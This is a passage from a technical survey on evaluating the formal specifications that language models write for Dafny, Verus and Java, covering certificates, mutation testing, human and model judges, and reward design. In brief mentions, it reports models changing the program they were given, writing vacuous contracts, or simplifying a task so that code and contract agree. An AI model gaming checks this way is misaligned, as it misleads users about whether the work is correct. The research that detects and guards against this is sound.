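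DafnyCert starts from a method that already verifies. This rules out infeasible contracts, because the method supplies an acceptable output for every allowed input. The method must also be deterministic, meaning it always returns the same output for the same input.

### Proving strength with two calls

To prove a contract strong, DafnyCert writes a second method that calls the original twice on equal inputs and requires the two results to be equal. For a method that returns the larger of two numbers, a simplified version looks like this:

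```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}

method CheckMax(a: int, b: int) returns (m1: int, m2: int)
  ensures m1 == m2
{
  m1 := Max(a, b);
  m2 := Max(a, b);
}
```

It may seem obvious that a deterministic method returns the same result twice. But Dafny checks these calls using only the contract of `Max`, not its body. If `CheckMax` verifies, then any two outputs y₁ and y₂ that the postcondition Q accepts for the same input x must be equal:

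Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂, for every allowed input x

The proof would fail without the second `ensures` line in `Max`, because for the inputs 3 and 5, `m1` could be 5 and `m2` could be 7.

Comparing two copies on the same inputs is a standard technique. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) describes using it to check that system models written by a language model are deterministic. That check compares the behaviour of the system models, whereas DafnyCert compares only what the contract guarantees.

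A contradictory precondition would make the proof succeed trivially, because anything follows from a contradiction. DafnyCert therefore adds `assert false` at the end of the second method and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it. This check can miss a contradiction that Dafny fails to find, so a strength certificate still depends on the assumption that at least one input satisfies the precondition.

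A proof can fail even when the contract is strong. One method in the study adds each number in a list to the next one. Its contract determines the length and every element of the result, but Dafny couldn't complete the proof without a hint that two lists with the same length and elements are equal. In all, 72 strong contracts needed hints that DafnyCert could not supply. For 59 of them, the hints included a lemma proved by induction.

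The proof technique revises an earlier check from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,389 algorithmic problems in Dafny. The earlier check calls the method only once, introduces an arbitrary value, assumes it satisfies the contract, and has Dafny try to prove that it equals the method's result. The proof correctly fails when `max >= a` is the only postcondition for a method that returns the larger of two numbers.

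The two checks are logically equivalent for simple values, but the older one fails more often on strong contracts. Dafny can use certain facts about a value returned by a method, such as that a returned array exists in memory, but it lacks these facts for an arbitrary value. The older check therefore failed on a method that squares every number in an array, even though the contract determines every element. Of the 587 strong contracts in the DafnyCert study, the older check proved 453 to be strong, and the new check proved 515.

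The older check could also pass a weak contract, because it doesn't compare an array that a method both changes and returns, or changes to the fields of the object that the method belongs to. Silva and colleagues found no contract in their data that it had wrongly passed. But the missed proofs do affect how to read the scores that Zeng and colleagues published for older benchmarks, such as 43% for DafnyBench. Some of the 57% that did not pass may still be strong.

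### Proving weakness with a second program

A certificate of weakness contains another program that verifies against the same contract, and an allowed input on which the two programs return different outputs. One example comes from a VeriEquivBench problem about a ladder. Given the heights of the existing rungs and the longest step a climber can take, the method should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top from the floor. The contract has a detailed precondition, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. DafnyCert found that this program verifies:

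```
method AddMinimumRungs(rungs: array<int>, dist: int) returns (result: int)
  // precondition, omitted here: at least one rung, positive and
  // strictly increasing heights, and a positive longest step
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The certificate's input is a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1. The climber needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462, so the original program correctly returns 462, while the program above returns 0. Dafny has proved that both programs meet the contract, so the contract accepts both answers and is weak, although the benchmark had labelled it strong.

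The disagreement proves nothing unless the input satisfies the precondition. The certificate checks this by running the precondition on the input, because proving it can be much harder. For example, Dafny may run out of time trying to prove that a particular list of 100 numbers is sorted, but a compiled program can check it immediately.

Before accepting a certificate, a separate validator checks that the original method and contract are unchanged and that the added code contains no shortcuts such as `assume`, then runs Dafny again. This makes it safe to accept certificates from a language model, even though models tend to alter the files they return. DafnyCert failed to certify 340 methods. The researchers wrote certificates for four of these by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the other 336 for about $90. All 340 certificates passed the validator.

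### Finding the second program

Mutants are a natural choice for the second program. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) had already introduced a tool that makes small changes to Dafny code and reports every mutant that still verifies against the unchanged contract. The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, a program's specifications rejected 82% of its mutants.

A surviving mutant is only a hint that a specification is weak, because the change may not affect the program's behaviour. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 survivors from 24 files, which took one person eight hours. They traced 77 to five weak specifications, found 157 equivalent to the original program, and judged the other 50 inconclusive. One of the weak specifications, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to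 contain the new value, so a method that left the tree unchanged would pass.

DafnyCert uses MutDafny to generate mutants and runs each surviving mutant and the original on up to 200 inputs. If their outputs differ, the mutant is not equivalent and the contract is weak, so nobody has to inspect the code. Finding an allowed input is often the hard part. The ladder problem, for example, requires a strictly increasing list, and random lists almost never are, so DafnyCert builds its inputs to fit common kinds of precondition. This raised the share of methods with at least one usable input from 88% to 96%. The search still found no allowed input for 107 of the 268 weak contracts it failed to certify.

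Silva and colleagues also added nine kinds of mutation, one of which replaces a method's whole body with default values, as in the ladder example. In a sample of 491 VeriEquivBench methods, 431 had weak contracts. The default-value mutation alone exposed 69% of these, because they accepted a program that does no work.

The certificates also show that mutation scores can be unreliable. DafnyCert had a score but no certificate for 324 methods, and the researchers later certified all of them by other means. Of the 72 strong contracts, 61 had accepted at least one mutant, and of the 252 weak contracts, 21 had rejected every mutant.

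*IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, instead changes the specification and keeps the code. It generates altered specifications and discards those that are no stricter than the original. If the program still verifies against one of the rest, the original permits behaviour that the program never shows. Suppose a contract for `Max` required `m >= a || m >= b`. Replacing "or" with "and" gives a stricter contract that the program still meets, which points to the missing requirement.

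IronSpec also checks whether the postconditions mention the input and whether they constrain the output. This check would flag a sorting method whose only postcondition is that the result is in order, which an empty list satisfies. To examine a specification more closely, the developer can write a small proof that it accepts or rejects a particular output. Applied to six real verified systems, these techniques found ten faults, and the systems' developers confirmed all of them. One was in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, where the specification allowed the encryption method to return a single zero byte for every message.

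### Labels that did not hold up

The DafnyCert study covers 3,910 verified methods. Most come from VeriEquivBench, and the rest from Dafny-Synthesis, a set of methods that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 wrote for basic programming exercises.

| Benchmark | Methods | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 |
| Total | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 |

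DafnyCert certified 3,570 of the methods (91.3%) automatically. It did slightly better on weak contracts (91.9%) than on strong ones (87.7%). A typical proof of strength took about 3 seconds, and a typical proof of weakness took 35.

Although 85% of the contracts are weak, many were weak by design, so this figure is not an error rate for language models. For each VeriEquivBench problem, Claude 4 Sonnet first translated the description into a specification that was meant to be complete, without having to write code that satisfied it. The model then wrote a verified program with an incomplete specification. The benchmark labels the first specification strong and the second weak.

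The certificates contradict the benchmarks' labels for 638 methods (16.3%). Some of these conflicts arise only because VeriEquivBench gives one label to a whole file, which may contain both strong and weak contracts. This problem does not affect the 1,534 files with a single method, where 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong (70.2%) were weak.

That figure probably overstates how often Claude's attempts at complete specifications were weak. DafnyCert can assess only methods that verify, so the researchers excluded 2,612 that did not. A loose contract is easier to verify, so the contracts that remained were probably looser than average. Some tasks may also have several right answers, in which case a weak contract can still be complete.

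Mistakes in the other direction were less common. Of the 1,175 single-method contracts labelled weak, 88 (7.5%) were strong. Silva and colleagues compared ten of these with the task descriptions, and all ten matched. In five cases, the specification labelled strong had no postcondition. Specifications were evidently labelled according to the step that produced them, without any check that the step had worked.

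In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) gave the two models 178 exercises. Two of the researchers then produced the Dafny-Synthesis labels by independently judging whether the postconditions of the verified methods were strong, weak or wrong. With the best prompt, which included similar worked examples, GPT-4 produced verified methods for 114 exercises. The researchers judged the postconditions strong for 103 of these, weak for 3 and wrong for 8. With only the task description, GPT-4 produced 104 verified methods, but 48 of them had no postcondition.

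The two researchers agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.94) but still overlooked the same omissions. The certificates show that 19 of the 185 contracts labelled strong in the DafnyCert study (10%) are weak. Lahiri's tests had already exposed some mislabelled contracts in this collection, including the one for the elements that two arrays share. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports three that human labelling had missed.

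### What strength leaves open

A strong contract can require the wrong output. In an earlier example, the contract that left the last number out of the sum is strong because it allows only one total. In Dafny-Synthesis, the only contract that was labelled weak but turned out to be strong had the same flaw. It allowed one output for each input, but not the one the exercise required, so the human label was a better guide to the intent.

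This becomes a serious problem when a model writes both the program and the contract, because it can make the two agree by simplifying the task. Zeng and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to write both for new problems, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 did best, but its program and contract passed the equivalence check on only 2.65% of the problems. Even the solutions that passed often simplified the task and did not do what the description required.

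A strong contract is easier to test. If the method verifies and its contract is strong, then for every allowed input the postcondition accepts the method's output and rejects everything else. Any test that compares the method's output with the right answer therefore also tests the postcondition, so testers don't need to invent wrong outputs for it to reject.

Tests of this kind don't cover inputs that the precondition wrongly excludes. For example, a contract for `Max` with the precondition `a == b` and the postcondition `m == a` is strong because it determines the result for every input it allows, but it guarantees nothing when the two numbers differ.

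A weak contract may be what the programmer wants. If the programmer can use any shortest path between two points, the contract should accept all of them, and a certificate of weakness will be easy to find. The right contract for `min_sublist` is weak for the same reason.

The same difficulty affects specifications of whole systems. In the IronSpec study, 61 altered specifications survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged that 13 of them pointed to intentional looseness. Eleven of the 13 came from one model of an attacker on a computer network. Such a model should permit as many actions as possible, so a stricter version would have made the system's safety proof less valuable.

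When a second program verifies against a specification, a person or a set of tests can judge whether that program is correct. Ma and colleagues did this in their work on project issues, writing twenty alternative programs to look for weaknesses in one specification. One program verified and also passed the project's hidden tests, so they accepted it as a legitimate solution to the issue. Two incorrect programs had verified against an earlier version of the specification, which exposed gaps in it.

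## Judging a specification by reading it

A certificate can prove that a contract accepts two different answers, but someone still has to decide which answers are right. Often a person does this by reading the specification and comparing it with what they wanted. Endres and colleagues proposed that programmers could review short assertions instead of whole programs. This would help only if programmers can tell a good assertion from a bad one.

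### The programmer experiment

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. They used 26 functions from HumanEval, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition from the 2023 experiment by Endres and colleagues. They left out trivial or very long assertions.

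Each participant worked through ten functions. For each, they saw the description, the code and one postcondition, usually with a comment explaining the postcondition in English. Participants were to assume that the code was right. They decided whether the postcondition was correct, rated how fully it captured the function's behaviour, and gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5.

The programmers approved 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart, but not well. If half of all postconditions were wrong, about 59% of the approved ones would be correct. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the answer was right or wrong. Experience with programming, with Python or with writing assertions made no detectable difference.

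The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. With shorter variable names, the incorrect postcondition was:

```
result == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])
```

For the lists `[1,1,2]` and `[1,4]` the correct answer is `[1]`, but the expression on the right keeps both 1s and gives `[1,1]`, so the assertion fails. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed that it was wrong, while 92% approved the correct version. These percentages come from small numbers of answers. The bias was reversed for a function that matches parentheses, where 82% recognised that the incorrect postcondition was wrong and only 18% recognised that the correct one was right.

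The comments were equivalent to the assertion, stricter, looser, or stricter in one respect and looser in another. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but even equivalent comments brought no significant gain over no comment. With looser comments, accuracy was lower than with no comment (54% against 63%) and confidence was higher (4.25 against 3.99). The accuracy difference was significant only between looser and equivalent comments (p = 0.037), so the evidence for harm is modest. A looser comment leaves out something that the assertion requires, so a reader can easily overlook an unwanted requirement.

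Participants' ratings of the correct postconditions also tended to rise with the bug-completeness score from the 2023 experiment. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, but the correlation was only 0.18, so a programmer's impression that an assertion covers everything is little help in deciding whether it does.

### How people look for errors

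To see how people reached their verdicts, the researchers asked ten more participants to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. The researchers chose the three functions with the largest gaps in the main experiment and two with small gaps. Most participants read the English first and then checked the assertion against it, often clause by clause.

Comparing an assertion with the description clause by clause works well when the assertion is missing a clause. One participant noticed at once that nothing in an assertion about integers required integers. The comparison works less well on the postcondition for shared elements, where each part seems to match part of the description: `sorted` for the order, `v in b` for membership in both lists, and `count(v) == 1` for the absence of repeats. The error appears only when the whole postcondition is evaluated on a list with a repeat.

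A failing example would expose an incorrect postcondition, but participants mostly tried one after they already suspected an error. They used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed an earlier suspicion. In the main experiment, participants who wrongly accepted an incorrect postcondition took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123, which fits this pattern.

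Of the 50 verdicts, 11 were wrong. Participants relied at least partly on intuition for 12 verdicts and got 7 of them wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused these mistakes, because participants may have relied on it more when an assertion was hard to judge.

In the main experiment, the odds of a right verdict were about twice as high for assertions that contained a type check or an arithmetic equality. Implications seemed harder to judge. How easy an assertion is to judge is a poor guide to its value, since type checks caught the fewest mutants in the 2023 study and equalities caught the most.

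All of these assertions were for small functions with good descriptions, and the readers were judging somebody else's intent. Longer contracts are probably harder to judge, though people may do better when the intent is their own. *SpecSyn* (2026), which presents a tool for writing specifications of real C programs, reports a small study of longer contracts in which 17 graduate students trained in the notation rated specifications for 14 functions. Their ratings of two tools' output did not differ significantly from their ratings of the reference specifications. The tools may have done well, but readers who could not spot errors would have produced the same result.

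### Models as judges

A model can read far more specifications than a person can. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge the specifications it had written for the Codeforces problems. The judge saw the problem, a few of its tests and the specification. These are its verdicts on the 527 that compiled:

| Result of the hidden tests | Judge approved | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all (336) | 310 | 26 |
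| Failed at least one (191) | 49 | 142 |

The judge approved 26% of the specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong. Its approval was still informative, since 86% of the specifications it approved had passed the tests, compared with 64% of all those that compiled. If half the specifications had been wrong, the figure would have been 78%, well above the programmers' 59%, although the tasks and errors were different. Some of the judge's 26 rejections of specifications that passed the tests may be justified, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong.

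A model that misread the problem when writing a specification may misread it the same way when judging that specification. The experiment did not include a second model as judge, so it doesn't show how many of the 49 errors came from repeated misreadings.

*VerusEval* used a separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to score each contract from 0 (unrelated, vacuous or contradictory) to 1 (fully consistent). In one version, the judge was given the generated file and inferred the intended behaviour from the program. In the other, it compared the contract with the reference.

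| Measure | Contracts in accepted files | Contracts in files that failed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, judge saw the program | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Mean score, judge saw the reference | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 46.8% | 14.5% |

A mean score and a success rate measure different things, so the first column does not show that the judge overrated the contracts by a factor of two. If every contract lacked one minor guarantee and the judge fairly gave each 0.9, the mean score would be 0.9 but the share of equivalent contracts would be zero. The 46.8% is also a lower limit on the share of equivalent contracts, because Verus fails to prove equivalence for some of them.

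The two judge scores also come from different comparisons. The score of 0.93 is weak evidence that the contracts match the intent, because the program the judge saw may itself be wrong. Still, the scores seem to reflect real differences between systems. Wang and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, AutoVerus averaged 0.78 and StarVerus 0.94 when the judge saw the program. AutoVerus's contracts more often had a vacuous postcondition. Measuring how often the judge is wrong would require its verdict on each contract alongside a reliable label.

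Work on Lean statements has such labels, though the statements are mathematical theorems rather than program contracts. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a model judged 84.5% of the statements correctly and caught 87% of the unfaithful ones. But on graduate-level mathematics, it flagged 78 of 143 statements as unfaithful, and only 40 of those were. Adding evidence from Lean's proof checker to the prompt did not improve its accuracy.

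Judges also make mistakes on formulas that look different but mean the same thing. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.5, most of them on difficult or disputed cases. The judge missed six subtle errors, such as the use of one predicate in place of another, and wrongly flagged logically equivalent formulas.

### Questions about concrete cases

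People in the think-aloud study seldom looked for a counterexample until they suspected a problem. A tool can find one for them and ask a question they can answer without reading formulas. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* presents one such tool, TiCoder. It helps people choose between candidate programs, but the idea also applies to specifications.

TiCoder prompts a model to write a set of programs and a set of tests, and runs every test on every program. It then selects the test that divides the programs most evenly. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test scores min(p, f) / max(p, f), so an even split scores 1 and a test that all programs pass or all fail scores 0. The user sees the selected test and answers that it is right, that it is wrong, or that the function need not handle the input. After either of the first two answers, TiCoder discards the programs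 whose results conflict with the answer and can show another test.

The same procedure can separate specifications. Here are three candidates for the duplicate-removal exercise, with their verdicts on possible outputs for `[1,2,3,2,4]`:

| Output | Every number in the output occurs once in the input | The output is exactly the numbers that occur once, in order | The output keeps one copy of every number, in order |
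|---|---|---|---|
| `[1,2,3,4]` | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `[3]` | accepts | rejects | rejects |

A programmer who says both outputs are wrong rules out the first and third candidates without reading any candidate. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) takes a related approach with Alloy, a language for modelling the structure of systems. It studies whether language models can write examples that a specification should accept and examples it should reject.

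Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, who had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that there was none. Four of the suggestions were faulty programs from GPT-3.5, and the other was the exercise's reference solution. Each participant did three tasks, one with each version of the assistant:

| Assistant | Share of tasks correct | Mental effort (0–100) | Average time |
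|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 0.40 | 45 | 328 seconds |
| First asks whether two tests are right | 0.84 | 28 | 284 seconds |
| First asks for the right output of two tests | 0.64 | 30 | 254 seconds |

Judging the tests significantly improved accuracy, while supplying the outputs did not. Both reduced reported effort, but the differences in time were not significant. Part of the gain comes from having fewer programs left to compare, which is the purpose of TiCoder. But the researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs, and a model won't always supply such tests.

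The mistakes show that concrete questions can still be difficult. One task asks for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer for `[1,2,4,6]` accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. After a wrong answer like this, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it, and they recommend letting users skip a question.

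They also ran TiCoder on larger benchmarks, with the reference program instead of a person answering the questions. On one set of basic Python exercises, a single right-or-wrong question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67% to 82%, and four more raised it only to 84%. These gains are an upper limit on what people would gain, since a reference program never misjudges an edge case. Most people also couldn't answer some of the questions, such as whether a proposed value for the hundredth prime number is right.

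### Agreement between code, description and contract

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a program, an English description and a contract all agree, without needing a person to answer questions. Dafny first verifies the program against the contract. GPT-4 then regenerates one of the three from another, and the tool compares the new version with the original. If the contract is too permissive, for example, a program written from the contract alone may behave differently from the original.

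They tested this on 60 small Dafny programs and on faulty versions of them. The table gives the results when each check had up to ten attempts and one success was enough:

| Check | Method of comparison | Correct examples passed (of 60) | Examples with a weakened contract rejected (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program meets contract | Dafny proof | 60 | 0 |
| Contract to program | five test inputs | 57 | 16 |
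| Description to contract | Dafny proof | 53 | 60 |
| Contract to description | GPT-4's judgement | 60 | 13 |
| Program to description | GPT-4's judgement | 60 | 0 |
| Description to program | five test inputs | 56 | 4 |

An example has to pass all six checks. Of the correct examples, 52 (87%) passed, and most of the failures occurred because GPT-4 is weak at Dafny. None of the 240 faulty versions passed. The check that tries to prove two contracts equivalent caught most of the weakened contracts. When GPT-4 compared two English descriptions instead, it missed 47 of the 60 weakened contracts, because it detected contradictions but often missed omissions.

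*claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) describes a tool based on this weaker step. One model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. Showing the second model the formal statement as well made its results 1.4 to 4.5 points worse. The programmers also gained nothing from seeing both the formula and an explanation.

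Clover also found errors that people had missed. Misu and colleagues had translated 50 Python exercises into Dafny by hand, and 33 of these were within Clover's scope. Clover accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were faulty. In five of the six, the precondition contradicted the description, for instance by excluding empty arrays that the description allowed. The sixth was meant to report whether one list occurs inside another. Its postcondition contained the constant `true` where the result should have been, so any return value satisfied it, and the program always returned false.

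This method needs a description that determines exactly one output for each input. If a task allows several answers, a regenerated program may return a different valid answer and fail the comparison. Two of the 50 exercises were out of scope for this reason, and another 15 were out of scope because they used helper functions.

A more serious failure occurs when the program, description and contract all contain the same mistake. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover cannot detect this, but they consider it rare and did not see it in their experiments. Those experiments could hardly have revealed it, because every faulty version changed only one or two of the three parts. In practice, one model may write all three from a short request. A model given a faulty program may also copy the bug into the contract, as Wang and colleagues found with C contest programs.

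Suppose a model takes "remove every number that occurs more than once" to mean that one copy should stay, and writes the description, contract and program accordingly. All six checks can pass. TiCoder's questions would not help if every candidate kept one copy, because no test would distinguish them. The programmer would see the mistake immediately if the tool showed the result for `[1,2,3,2,4]`, so showing a few examples with repeats, empty lists and other unusual inputs is useful even when all the candidates agree.

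## Improving a specification with feedback and training

A programmer who sees a specification give the wrong answer for `[1,2,3,2,4]` can ask the model to fix it. Tools can automate this exchange, and what they report back determines which errors the model can correct:

- Compiler messages expose misuse of the notation, which Zhang and Zhai reduced by adding a short guide to the prompt.
- Verifier messages expose postconditions that are too strict for the program, preconditions that are too permissive for it, and missing loop invariants.
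- Valid inputs with their right outputs expose conditions that are too strict, and invalid inputs expose preconditions that are too permissive.
- Wrong outputs expose postconditions that are too permissive. As Prasetya and colleagues point out, running the correct program cannot produce a wrong output, so a tool has to run mutants or alter a right output.

### One repair by hand

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use a Dafny method that returns the largest number in an array. Slightly rewritten, it looks like this:

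```
method Max(values: array<nat>) returns (largest: int)
  requires values.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < values.Length ==> largest >= values[j]
{
  if values.Length == 0 { return -1; }
  largest := values[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < values.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= values.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> largest >= values[j]
  {
    if values[i] > largest { largest := values[i]; }
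    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny accepts this contract even though its postcondition is too weak. For `[3,1,4,1,5]` the right output is 5, but the postcondition also allows 100, because 100 is at least as large as every element. Adding `ensures largest in values[..]` fixes this by requiring the result to come from the array.

With only that clause added, verification fails, even though the program is correct. After the loop, Dafny can use only what the invariants establish, and neither requires `largest` to be an element of `values`. The loop therefore needs a third line, `invariant largest in values[..]`. This invariant holds at the start because `largest` is `values[0]`, and it remains true because each pass either leaves `largest` unchanged or sets it to `values[i]`. When the loop ends, the invariant is the new postcondition, so verification succeeds.

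The precondition has the opposite fault. It excludes empty arrays, although the method handles them by returning −1. To cover them, the repair removes the precondition and uses these postconditions:

```
  ensures values.Length == 0 ==> largest == -1
  ensures values.Length > 0 ==> largest in values[..]
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < values.Length ==> largest >= values[j]
```

The early return satisfies the first clause, and the loop now runs only on arrays with at least one element, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. The repair assumes that the programmer wants −1 for an empty array because that is what the program returns.

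A single score for the whole contract would not have shown that the postcondition needed tightening and the precondition loosening. *Spec-Harness*, by Misu and colleagues, demonstrates this with a contract for swapping the case of a letter, which has the same two faults. The contract scores 0.36 on FormalBench's completeness measure, the share of mutants that fail verification. Removing the faulty precondition raises the score only to 0.39, and that gain comes from a mutant that OpenJML, for an unrelated reason, could not prove safe.

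### Where verifier feedback levels off

Misu and colleagues also tested the limits of verifier feedback. They first ran the prompts from SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench with six models on SpecGen's 120 Java methods and 662 of FormalBench's. The best combinations of prompt and model produced a contract that OpenJML accepted for 68.3% of the SpecGen methods and 37.6% of the FormalBench methods.

They then used GEPA, an optimiser that reads a model's failed attempts and rewrites the prompt. GPT-4o wrote the contracts and also proposed the new prompts. A verified contract scored 1, one with a single verification error 0.3, one with several 0.1, and one with a syntax error 0. These are the shares of contracts that OpenJML accepted on methods kept out of the optimisation:

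| Starting prompt | SpecGen's methods, before | After | FormalBench's methods, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 39.8% | 46.6% | 17.8% | 18.6% |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 46.6% | 44.1% | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| Worked examples split into simpler steps | 45.8% | 45.8% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The optimiser repaired the weakest prompt, but none of its prompts beat the best handwritten one. The experiment used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so this result may partly reflect that model's limits.

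A higher acceptance rate would have been weak evidence of better contracts. Of the 14,936 contracts that OpenJML accepted in the first experiment, 22.7% had no postcondition, and 5.6% came with a program that the model had changed. Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model, had the highest acceptance rates, 94.2% and 66.9%. It starts with many conditions built from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. But a verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted contracts with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

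### Giving agents four scores

Spec-Harness gives a contract four scores, one for each kind of error it can contain. To check an input and output, it replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes both values. The verifier then tries to prove each verdict, as in *Verus-SpecGym*, but Spec-Harness doesn't count checks that the verifier can't decide.

Running the method gives the right outputs, and small changes to those, such as adding or subtracting 1 or 2 or substituting 0, give the wrong ones. An input is invalid if the method crashes or runs out of time on it.

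Misu and colleagues count a contract as adequate if its postcondition accepts at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejects at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Only 35.6% of the accepted contracts met this threshold. The threshold is a rough guide to quality, since it matched the judgement of two doctoral students on 67 of 100 contracts. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs.

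They then gave these scores to three coding agents. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI's Codex and VeriAct, an agent the team built for this task, ran GPT-6.1 Sol. Every agent could use the verifier and had ten tool calls per method. In one condition it could also request the four scores, with the aim of reaching 0.75 on both postcondition scores. The final evaluation used different inputs from the feedback. Each set had 120 methods, and a contract had to verify to count as adequate:

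| Agent | Methods | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores | Adequate, without scores | Adequate, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | SpecGen's | 88% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
| Claude Code | SpecGen's | 86% | 74% | 52% | 62% |
| VeriAct | SpecGen's | 90% | 88% | 57% | 63% |
| Codex | FormalBench's | 74% | 69% | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Code | FormalBench's | 68% | 45% | 23% | 28% |
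| VeriAct | FormalBench's | 87% | 68% | 25% | 28% |

The share of adequate contracts rose in all six comparisons. The rise was statistically significant for Codex on both sets and for Claude Code on SpecGen's methods. Each agent ran only once per method, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Codex's preconditions also improved, although its target covered only postconditions.

Most of the agents verified fewer contracts once they had the scores, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove within ten tool calls. On 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a contract that met the target but did not verify. However, among the contracts that Claude Code did verify on FormalBench's methods, the adequate share rose from 34% to 61%, an improvement that acceptance rates alone would not show.

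### Revising over several turns

SpecMind, the system from Le and colleagues, gives the model feedback from tests and mutants instead of a verifier. At each turn, the model either tries a draft assertion or submits a final one. The tool reports whether the assertion passes all the tests and whether it catches all the mutants, and earlier drafts and results stay in the prompt. The model decides when to stop, up to a turn limit, and the tool keeps the best submission.

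Two intermediate methods show where Llama 4 Scout's gain on the EvalPlus exercises came from:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Test-correct | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 73.3% | 36.0% |
| Independent attempts, without feedback to the model | 12 | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| Resubmission after feedback | 12 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Drafts before submission (SpecMind's full method) | 12 | 99.4% | 89.6% |

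Of the 54-point gain in completeness, about 17 points came from having more attempts, 33 from feedback, and 4 from letting the model try out drafts first. The feedback used the same mutants as the final scores. A second model, GLM-4.7, improved even more, from 12.4% to 87.6%.

Trying out drafts did help on the exercise that asks for the largest number in a list that occurs at least as often as its own value, or −1 if there is none. With plain resubmission, the model added the requirements that the number occur often enough and be the largest. But all its assertions allowed −1 for any list, so a program that always returned −1 still passed after 12 attempts. When the model could try out drafts, it stopped doing this on the fifth turn and allowed −1 only if no number qualified.

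The full method never reached its target of 90% completeness on 23 of 159 exercises. For these, Le and colleagues showed the model a mutant that its postcondition had missed and allowed four more turns. The postconditions for 22 of the 23 exercises were then correct, and 14 reached the target. Some of these might have reached it with the extra turns alone. When the model saw missed mutants from the start and had no extra turns, 9 reached the target.

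Le and colleagues also tested postconditions on 384 incorrect solutions to competition problems, each paired with a correct one. With up to three submissions, SpecMind's postconditions distinguished the correct solution from the incorrect one in 34.6% of pairs, compared with 16.2% for independent attempts. With up to ten, the figures were 39.6% and 27.9%, so repeated sampling narrowed the gap. The full method costs about a quarter of a cent per exercise with Llama 4 Scout.

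### Rewarding strength during training

Feedback during a task improves one contract at a time, while training can make a model write better contracts at the first attempt. Huang and colleagues train a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight sets of annotations for each program and receives a reward for each set. Training then makes the outputs with above-average rewards in that group more likely.

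If the reward depended only on verification, `ensures true` would earn as much as an exact contract. Weak contracts are also easier to prove, so they would make up a larger share of the successes, and training would make them more common. SpecRL therefore gives half of its reward for strength:

r = 0.05·E + 0.15·C + 0.30·V + 0.50·(wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs tested)

E is 1 if the answer contains a usable file, C is 1 if the file compiles, and V is 1 if it verifies. Each is 0 otherwise. A file that fails one stage gets no credit for the later ones.

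For `Max`, the example test set contains the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3 for `[3,1,4,1,5]`, and 99 for the empty array. The original contract rejects only the output 3, so its reward is 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625. Adding `largest in values[..]` and its invariant raises the reward to 0.875, and also covering empty arrays raises it to 1.

Trivial contracts, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, score 0, as do files that change the program or use `assume`. Without this rule, `ensures true` would score 0.50, more than the 0.20 given to a nontrivial contract that compiles but fails verification.

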